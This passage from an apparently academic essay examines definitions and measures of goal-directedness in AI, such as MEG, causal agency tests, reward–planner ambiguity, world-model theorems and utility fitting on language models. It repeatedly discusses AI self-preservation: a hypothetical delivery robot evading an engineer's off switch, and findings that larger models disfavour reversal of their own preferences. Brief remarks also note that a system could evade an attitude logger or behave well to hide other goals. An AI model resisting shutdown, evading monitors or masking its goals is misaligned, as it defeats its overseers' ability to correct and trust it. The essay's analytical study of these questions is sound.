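Let π be the system's actual policy, let x be whatever its decision depends on, and let n be the number of actions available. Then

MEG(π) = max over model policies m of E[Σ (log m(d | x) − log(1/n))]

where the sum is over the system's decisions, E is the average over what happens when it follows π, and the logarithms are natural. In other words, we find the model policy that best predicts the system and measure how far it improves on a random guess.

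Now take a choice between two actions, one of which is better. If the system takes the better one with probability q, the model policy that predicts it best does the same, and the score is

log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)

| Chance of taking the better action | MEG |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | log 2, or about 0.69 |
| 0.8 | about 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | log 2, or about 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it, because its behaviour is no more likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

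The toy mouse reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.19 if x is the position of the cheese. If x is the sensor reading, it scores 0.69, because it always takes the better action given the reading. The mouse behaves the same way in both calculations, but in the first we treat its mistakes as weak pursuit of the goal, and in the second we attribute them to poor information. So even this behavioural measure needs something like a belief to distinguish a misinformed agent from one that pursues its goal weakly.

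MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. Policies that were optimal for a single goal square scored 37.8. When three squares counted as the goal, optimal policies scored 16.8, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. These scores are much higher than log 2 because they add up over many decisions, so comparing them directly with the toy mouse's score would be misleading.

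If we don't know the goal, we can look for the utility function that gives the highest score. This could bring back Shah's problem, because a utility function that depends on the system's own actions can give any deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and excluding the actions. The score then depends on which variables we choose, so a system that strongly pursues something we didn't think to measure can get a low score.

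The measure also describes only the situations in which we apply it. Suppose one toy mouse follows its sensor and another always goes right, and we test both with a perfect sensor and all the cheese on the right. Both always take the better action, so both score log 2. If we moved the cheese to the left, only the first mouse would follow it.

### What would change the behaviour

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

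Their main example is also a mouse, though this one can learn from earlier runs. There is ice on the track, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If we put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time instead, going left becomes the better choice. The same happens if we leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three quarters of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese will change direction in both cases once it has had time to learn.

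We can't tell by watching whether the mouse has learned to go right or can only go right, because its movements are the same in both cases as long as the ice and the cheese stay as they are. Even if we saw the mouse and the cheese change sides together, the person who places the cheese might be following the mouse. We have to intervene by changing the ice or the cheese ourselves while holding everything else fixed. We also have to let the mouse learn about the change before we check its policy, because a mouse that slips on unexpected ice still wants the cheese.

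Adapting to a change is still not enough. A puddle shrinks when the weather gets warmer, but not because of anything that shrinking achieves. Kenton and colleagues therefore also check whether the adaptation continues when the action's effects are cut off. The mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice if its movements made no difference to what it got, whereas the puddle would go on shrinking.

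A similar experiment separates final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose we give the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. If it stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The result depends on which variables the model includes. If we left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its final goal.

Kenton and colleagues used the definition to correct an earlier safety analysis. A system that recommends content may learn to push users towards extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict. In an earlier paper, Tom Everitt, who also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and several colleagues had proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. They had argued that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues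 pointed out that developers usually build such a model from data on past users. If people reacted differently to the content, the model would change, and so would the system's policy. The system could therefore still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way. This reasoning does not depend on whether the system really wants to influence them.

### What each definition takes as given

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent on its own. If we replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in cold rooms. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently for a cooler. The toy mouse is similar. If we crossed the wires to its motor, it would keep running away from the smell of cheese, but its builder would notice and fix it. Most systems trained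 by reinforcement learning are in the same position once training ends, because they adapt only if somebody retrains them.

| Definition of having a goal | What we have to supply | Toy mouse | Thermostat | Rock in a pipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal states update and act like an optimal solver's | The system's boundary and workings, and a decision problem | yes | yes | yes, trivially |
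| Behaviour is optimal in some imagined world | The system's boundary and full policy | yes | yes | yes, trivially |
| A goal helps to predict the actions (MEG) | Decision and target variables, and an environment in which to try other policies | 0.19 or 0.69 | high | 0, or high if we treat its size as a choice |
| The policy would adapt to different effects | A causal model and the ability to intervene | only with its builder | only with its designers | no |

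The thermostat gets the same result as the toy mouse in the first row because the two are formally the same machine. In both, a reading sets a switch that determines the output. If we relabel the mouse's decision problem, we attribute to the thermostat the false belief that heating the room has no effect on the next reading, but the thermostat still passes.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the causal definition relies on an arbitrary label. We could describe the cheese's position as an event that the toy mouse reacts to, or as part of how its world works, which its policy adapts to. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only under the second description, although the causes and effects are the same. This is a fair objection to a yes-or-no test. But they also concede that their own measure may not carry over to new situations,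 and suggest that applying it to the results of interventions might fix this.

### The four steps with each meaning of "goal"

The safety argument starts from the claim that sufficiently capable AI systems will pursue goals. If a system has a goal whenever its behaviour can be consistently interpreted as pursuing one, practically everything has goals, including rocks. It then no longer follows that a system will pursue whatever would help it achieve its goals. One goal we can attribute to a machine is to act exactly as it does, and more resources would not help with that. The beliefs we attribute to it may also describe a world with no off switch. For the conclusion to follow, we would have to assume that the system's beliefs about shutdown and resources are roughly accurate, and that shutdown and resources would affect what it is trying to achieve. These assumptions require much more than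 a consistent interpretation, though they do not require consciousness.

MEG makes the first step a testable claim that comes in degrees. Capable systems will probably score well on the tasks they perform, because random actions rarely complete a difficult task. It is harder to infer from a high score that a system would resist shutdown. A delivery robot tested only on days when nobody tried to switch it off gets the same score whether or not it would resist.

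One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems supports part of the missing step. If a system's decisions can affect a target only through certain other variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, if the robot's morning decisions can affect the evening's deliveries only through the state of the world at noon, the robot must be at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the deliveries. But the theorem covers the whole state at noon, including the robot's position, its battery and the parcels on board, so it does not establish that the robot aims specifically to be switched on. We could measure that aim separately, but only in tests where somebody tries to switch the robot off.

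The causal definition comes closest to the property the safety argument depends on. An engineer on her way to the off switch changes the effects of the robot's actions, because standing still no longer leads to more deliveries. A robot that adapts to such changes would act differently. Kenton and colleagues' proofs assume that agents respond optimally to every change the proofs cover, which is about as strong as the assumption behind the power-seeking theorems. A real system may adapt to a blocked road but not to an engineer. A robot that can learn about the engineer and adapt on the same afternoon is more dangerous than one that changes its policy only when somebody retrains it, because retraining gives the developers a chance to notice the change before they send the robot out again.

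The last step of the argument, that such systems endanger people, depends on what the systems can do. None of the definitions measures that ability, and under most of them a thermostat has a goal.

The engineer can also use the causal definition to find out why a robot avoids her. She arranges for a second robot to deliver the remaining parcels if the first one is off, and lets the first robot learn this. If it then lets her switch it off, it was staying on only to get the parcels delivered. If it still avoids her, either it values staying on for its own sake, or staying on serves some other goal that she left out of her model.

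## What behaviour leaves open about the inside of a system

Suppose an engineer knows a delivery robot's whole policy, so she can predict what it will do in every situation it might meet. She knows it will drive away when she comes to switch it off, but she may still not know why, or what would happen if she changed something inside it.

### One policy, opposite motives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how a computer could learn what people want by watching them. They divided an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

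At least three pairs fit any policy:

- The planner takes the action with the highest score, and R gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest score, and the reward function is −R.
- The planner follows π whatever the rewards are, and every reward is 0.

The first pair uses the same device as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. The second pair is an example of a general rule. If p and R fit a policy, then so do −R and a planner that treats −R exactly as p treats R. So if we can interpret someone as pursuing her own good fairly competently, we can also interpret her as trying to ruin herself and failing. Watching her in more situations would not show which interpretation is right, because π already specifies what she does in all of them. The two people who made the same bets on rain were easier to tell apart, since giving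 them umbrellas changed how one of them bet.

Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs are only descriptions, but an engineer could build three robots that really had these parts. Each would drive away when she approached. They would respond differently if she then changed the stored scores to 0 for driving away and 1 for stopping:

| Robot's rule | Original scores (drive away, stop) | Before the change | After the change |
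| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| take the highest score | 1, 0 | drives away | stops |
| take the lowest score | −1, 0 | drives away | drives away |
| ignore the scores | 0, 0 | drives away | drives away |

If she entered the two new scores the other way round, only the second robot would stop. A behaviourist could count her change as one more situation, but would have to mention the stored scores to describe it, so the account would no longer be purely behavioural.

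The second robot is just as disposed to drive away as the first. Its scores are penalties it minimises, so they don't mean it secretly wants to be switched off. The ambiguity is more serious for people, because they often fail to do what they want. It also matters to a developer retraining a network, because two networks with the same policy can respond differently to the same training.

### Why simplicity does not help

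It would be natural to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and argued as follows:

1. We can calculate the policy from any pair that fits it, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Given the policy, we need only a few more lines of program to construct each of the three pairs above.
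3. So all three are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function also takes only a few extra symbols, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its opposite. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which a single symbol stood for the correct pair. Taking running time into account does not change the result.

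This weakens the earlier suggestion to prefer simple utility functions. That suggestion works if we know that the agent maximises something, but if the planner is unknown too, the simplest reward function is 0 everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair for a human being is more complex than these three, because it has to describe every bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A chess program has no such quirks, so the shortest description of its policy may well be a search procedure plus the rules for winning. Even then, simplicity alone is not enough reason to call the search the planner and winning the goal, because we could also call the whole program a planner that ignores its rewards. To justify the more natural description, we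 would have to look at how the program works.

A poker example shows how looking inside a system can help. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the cards favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If we could read her algorithm, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she expects to win, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when she expects to lose. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we would also have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" really stood for her chance of winning.

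### A machine that looks up its answers

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that behaves intelligently without working anything out. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with that sentence and types the next line. After each further reply, it finds a conversation that starts with the whole exchange so far and again types the next line.

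Block's machine could discuss anything for an hour, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He did not require the system to work as people do, and allowed that Martians with quite different mental processes could still be intelligent.

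Block extended the idea to a robot with a stored response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds. If this robot's table of responses made it evade engineers, the table would also include responses to a locked door, a second engineer or an offer of more parcels. Functionalists could deny that the robot believed or wanted anything, because none of its states plays the role of a belief or desire. But it would be just as hard for the engineer to switch off as a robot that did have beliefs and desires. So if the table is complete, the robot's internal structure affects whether it has a mind but not how dangerous it is. This supports restating the safety argument in terms of behaviour.

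However, nobody could build such a table. Block considers an estimate based on 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation of 100 sentences. That gives

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Arranging them as a tree would avoid much repetition. If the machine stored one reply to each possible remark and each side spoke 50 times, it would need about 10<sup>750</sup> replies, which is still far too many. A robot would be no easier. Suppose its camera took one picture a second, with only 100 cells that could each be black or white. In a minute it could see any of

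(2<sup>100</sup>)<sup>60</sup> ≈ 10<sup>1806</sup>

sequences of pictures.

Block replied that he needed only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) answers that a machine that merely memorised its replies could not pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's conversation from a person's. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects to letting intelligent beings create the machine's table of replies by acting them out.

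The table's size matters more for safety than it does for Block's argument, because the safety argument is about machines that people might build. If a machine copes with far more situations than it could store, it must work out its responses from something more compact that it reuses. That gives us some reason to expect it to cope with a new situation too. It also affects how an engineer could correct the machine. She could change one entry in a table without affecting the others, but changing a part that the machine uses in every situation could alter its behaviour in all of them.

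Block thought a system might be compact and still not be intelligent. He also imagined a computer that controls a robot by calculating the movements of every particle in a particular person's body. It would need no enormous table, but he thought it would not be intelligent either. For the engineer, though, the simulation would contain something that worked like the person's beliefs and desires, as Häggström's copied brain would.

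### What a capable agent must have learned

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that agents with certain abilities must have learned a world model. In their theorems, a world model describes how the environment works and how likely different outcomes are. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model need not include every detail.

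Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent that makes a single decision. They made four main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the environment, as when a program makes a diagnosis.
- We know how the agent's score depends on its decision and the environment.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent still decides well after a wide range of changes to the environment, including changes that happen only with some probability.

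They proved that, for almost all such tasks, we can work out from the agent's decisions what causes what among the things that affect its score, and with what probabilities. The result is exact if the agent always decides optimally. If it does slightly worse, the result is approximate and may miss weak causes.

We can recover the model by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a program gets a point for guessing correctly whether a valve is open, and it normally guesses "closed". We tell it that somebody will force the valve open with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. As we increase q, it switches to "open" at q = 0.375. Both guesses must be equally good at that point, so if p is the chance that the valve is open when nobody interferes,

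0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5

and p = 0.2. We can then force a nearby pump to run and repeat the test. If the program now switches at a different point, it has learned that the pump affects the valve.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions change the environment. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules. The agent can observe it fully, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

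Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is ½ and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of n = 51 steps and at most 0.01 for n = 5,001. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the 0.1 limit requires goals of 101 steps. So even a rather unreliable agent must have learned a good model if it can pursue long enough goals.

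Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with probability 0.7 and then closes again. We tell it to push ten times and aim for either at most r openings or more than r, whichever it prefers. An optimal robot chooses the more likely result. We try r = 0, then r = 1, and so on, and see from its actions when it switches from "more than r" to "at most r". It switches at r = 7, because the probability of seven or fewer openings is about 0.62, while that of six or fewer is only 0.35. From the switch alone, we can work out that the door opens with a probability between about 0.645 and 0.741. More pushes would narrow the range.

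The proof needs only n of these either-or goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that agents cannot fully observe. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the model with low average error.

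Agents that pursue only goals they can achieve with their next action are an exception. They can be optimal without having learned any of the probabilities, because they only have to pick the best action. The case for a world model therefore depends on long tasks, which are also the tasks that Soares thought would require wanting.

### Beliefs without standing desires

These theorems support attributing something close to beliefs to an agent. A machine that could pursue long goals in a building must have learned how the doors there behave. The theorems show what the agent has learned about its real environment, whereas Savage's theorem assigns probabilities to any agent whose choices are consistent enough.

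But Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem would also apply to an enormous lookup table with the information about the door spread across its entries. A belief should also guide action, so to attribute one to the machine we need to know how it uses the information. The world model may also be inaccurate for unlikely events. The theorem does not cover a shutdown from which the machine can never return, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

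We learn even less about desires from the theorems, because the goals are inputs. The robot at the door tries for many openings or few, depending on what we ask. It could meet every condition while keeping no goal of its own between requests, like the language model in Christiano's example. Supplying the goals also lets Richens and colleagues avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They know what the agent is supposed to achieve and assume it is reasonably good at achieving it, which rules out a robot that always does the opposite. Someone who doesn't know a machine's goal can't use this approach.

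### Reading attitudes from the mechanism

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes looking for beliefs and goals inside AI systems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability already try to explain these systems by their internal workings, and often look for concepts. Chalmers thinks finding concepts is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents, since expecting a war is different from aiming for one.

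Chalmers wants to build a "thought logger", a program that would take the facts about a system's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and list the system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour, whereas David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers's project is closer to Lewis's, and has the advantage that we can examine an AI system's computations in far more detail than we can examine a brain.

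Researchers can already do parts of this. In one experiment, they trained a network on the board game Othello and could read from its internal activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activity to represent a different piece on a square, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is better evidence of a belief than the world-model theorems provide, because it shows that the network's representation of the board affects which moves it chooses.

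Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", it did not mention the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had changed something more fragile than an ordinary belief.

Goals are harder to find than beliefs. To train a program that recognises a belief about an Othello board, researchers need to know what is on the board. A program that recognises goals would have to be trained on systems whose goals were already known, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method without such examples. Other methods find millions of features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but do not clearly show whether the system believes something, wants it or is only considering it. What a state represents may also depend on the system's surroundings. On many theories,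 a state represents water only if it has the right connection to water, so a complete record of the computation might not show what the state represents.

Chalmers uses a notion of attitude broad enough to cover systems without minds. Even a thermostat, in this sense, can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and aim at 70. A follower of Searle or Strawson could therefore use a thought logger while denying that it recorded real beliefs or desires. They could use the log to restate the safety argument in functional terms.

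Chalmers admits that we might predict a system better from its algorithm than from its attitudes. But a list of attitudes could be easier to understand, include the system's reasons and reveal patterns that a step-by-step account would miss. The engineer could use it to tell whether her robot drives away to finish its deliveries or to stay switched on, without arranging a test. She could also find a goal that the robot has not yet had a chance to pursue. Chalmers does not think logging attitudes would make AI safe, since a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade the logger.

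## Evidence from language models

Nobody has yet built Chalmers's thought logger, so researchers who want to know whether a language model believes or wants something mostly work from what it writes and does. One advantage they have over psychologists is that they can ask the same model about the same case hundreds of times, each time with no record of its earlier answers.

### One number for a belief

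In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on interpretationism, which ties belief to successful prediction. They inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and checked how well it predicted the model's other answers.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had an unknown fact that the model had to judge:

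- In medicine, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the party game Werewolf, where some players secretly work against the rest, it read a transcript and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf.
- In social science, it read about two versions of a survey experiment and judged whether the first would give a higher average result than the second.

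Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the fact was (as a number, in words, and as a choice between ranges). One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 also asked for a decision but specified how to make it. Four gave a probability threshold, four gave the relative severity of the two possible mistakes, and four offered a bet.

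These 12 prompts came in matching sets. Suppose a bet gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. It is worth taking if the probability of disease is more than

1/(r + 1)

which is 20 per cent when r = 4. The matching prompts told the model to screen the patient if the probability was at least 20 per cent, or said that missing a sick patient was four times as costly as screening a healthy one. A model that puts the probability at 25 per cent should say yes to all three. When r = 2 the threshold is 33.3 per cent, and it should say no to all three.

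Let z be the model's degree of belief about a case. The formula for its chance of saying yes to decision prompt j is

log odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log odds of z)

where the log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). The number αⱼ affects how high z must be before yes becomes the likelier answer, and βⱼ is how sharply the answer changes around that point. Smolin and Wilder required βⱼ to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. They also assumed that the probability the model reports varies randomly around z, which puts z on the scale of a probability.

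Without such restrictions the exercise would be trivial, for much the same reason that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If the formula could take any form, a single number with enough decimal places could encode all 16 answers, whatever they were. After fixing the form, the researchers estimated α and β from some of the cases and tested the result on others. In one test they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, and in another they inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers.

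They measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, for which guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models the score was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The score was much lower for weaker models. Using two numbers instead of one, or a more flexible formula, made no detectable difference. They also checked whether a model's decisions contained information about the truth that z had missed, which would mean the model was using more than its supposed belief. The decisions of highly capable models contained very little such information.

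The tests on new kinds of question matter more for safety, because the safety argument concerns situations that nobody has observed. Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two of the three kinds of decision prompt and predicted answers to the third kind. They did the same with two domains and a third, and then with a new kind of prompt in a new domain. To make this possible, they used one α and one β throughout and took the threshold t from the prompt:

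log odds of yes = α + β × (log odds of z − log odds of t)

For the most capable models, the predictions still separated the yes answers from the no answers almost perfectly, and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were considerably worse than before. This is good evidence that the same belief guides a capable model's answers to different questions. But every question involved a one-off decision about a single unknown fact, which is very different from the position of an agent that has worked for hours and then learns it will be shut down.

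Weaker models often gave inconsistent answers to equivalent prompts, such as needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on the matching threshold. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether these models have beliefs, since the models' answers may still depend on one underlying quantity that they fail to turn into numbers consistently. The strongest models largely avoided this problem, and asking them for a probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of using all the other answers. An evaluator can therefore often find out what a capable model believes by asking it, at least when the model has no reason to misreport it.

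The experiment gives much less support for desires. Twelve of the 13 decision prompts specified how the model should weigh the possible results. If the model screens a patient with a 25 per cent risk because the prompt set the threshold at 20 per cent, we learn that it has an estimate and follows instructions. These instructions also help the design work well for beliefs. We did not know what the money was worth to Ada and Ben when they bet on rain, but here the prompt fixes the stakes, and the model also reports its probability.

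### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something closer to desires. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

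Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The more capable the model, the better such utilities fitted its choices. One check was whether preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, as in the money pump. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1 per cent of the time. The utilities these models gave to gambles were also closer to the expected utilities than those of smaller models. They tended to value intermediate states according to where those states would lead. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Simple programs could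 also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the ranking is represented inside the models.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues used the way utility rose with the number of lives saved to calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Two other findings are more relevant to the safety argument. More capable models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which AI gained coercive power, which is reassuring. But larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. This looks like the first sign of a system that protects its goals, though Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

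The forced choice may have produced some of these preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 of the same countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when they added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 24 models. When the models could answer that they had no preference or that it depended, they did so for 48.2 to 100 per cent of questions about their stated preferences.

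A neutral answer is not conclusive either. Developers train models to say that all lives are equally valuable, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such a preference when asked outright. Choosing at random would not produce a consistent ranking of countries, so something in the model must favour one over another. But it may only break ties. A shopper who must take one of two equally good apples may always take the redder one, yet never walk across the shop to get it. Forcing an answer also makes it hard to detect gaps in preference. The collector who could not say whether she would rather have her painting or a sculpture would seem to have a preference if she could only answer "A" or "B".

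### Do the preferences motivate anything?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. The study first repeated the fitting procedure with seven models, using political policies and numbers of lives saved, sorted by country, religion or animal species, as the outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In one version the model had ranked that outcome high, and in the other it had ranked it low. Three other language models judged which entry was better without being told what was at stake.

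| First prompt, compared with second | How often the first entry won |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome, compared with dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for a special effort, compared with no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

The first result was no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Asking the models for more effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it. Larger differences in utility did not improve the work. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 people, the models produced no better work than in a competition with nothing at stake.

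Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual methods of fitting utilities do not find desires that motivate the models. This is a reasonable reading, but a desire leads to action only together with a belief. A model might prefer that the lives be saved but not believe that the sponsor exists, or that a better essay would make a difference. The result for harmful causes counts somewhat against this explanation, because the models evidently took in what the prize would pay for. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have reacted to the harmful text without thinking about consequences.

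The models wrote worse entries when the sponsor put the money toward harmful causes, even though the prompt asked for the best possible entry and did not tell them to care how the money was used. So the models had a disposition that came from training and interfered with the task in the prompt. Most people would approve of this disposition, but one that developers had not intended could interfere in the same way.

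Essay writing is also an odd test of the preferences that matter for safety, because a machine deciding whether to let an engineer switch it off is choosing between actions rather than deciding how hard to try. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 paper by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. This suggests that preferences may influence a model's choices even when they do not affect its effort. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and they acknowledge that motivating preferences could appear in other settings.

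In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then had to carry out the ones they chose. They chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and all 20 had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks. A model that prefers interesting work might steer a user towards it, which would be a mild form of pursuing a goal the user did not set.

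Preferences may also be quite easy to change. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' investment choices were almost perfectly transitive. It also found that further training could set one open model's risk tolerance to different target levels, which its choices matched closely. Christiano's objection to Soares was that a goal is dangerous when people cannot control it, and this model's developers could control its attitude to risk. But they had to know which preference to change and have a way to measure it.

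### Effort towards a given goal

Measures of goal-directedness usually reward success, and so confuse a system that does not try with one that cannot do the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses. Their measure is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

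Suppose a model has to build a tower from two of several blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring would let it reach 19 cm, and it actually reaches 18 cm. Its score is 3/4, because it gained 3 of the 4 cm that its skill could have added to the random average. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it builds as high as its skill allows.

The towers were in a simulated world with three to five blocks. Every measurement was slightly wrong, but the model could take any number of them. Everitt and colleagues tested each model's component skills separately, for instance by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do in the larger task if it used those skills fully.

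Most of the eight models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, including a separate one in which a tower kept falling down and the model could give up or rebuild it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

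Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024. Agents have since become far better at long tasks, so the scores are probably out of date. The models' consistent ranking is more informative, because it suggests that how fully a model uses its ability is a fairly stable characteristic, separate from the ability itself.

The test covers only goals given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that the model pursues its task weakly, or that it also pursues something else. A high score would not show which goal the model has in the long run. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of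 good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals might find it useful to behave well.

### Incoherent mistakes

If today's models had stable goals of their own, we might expect their failures to follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for one by giving models the same question at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

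error = bias² + variance

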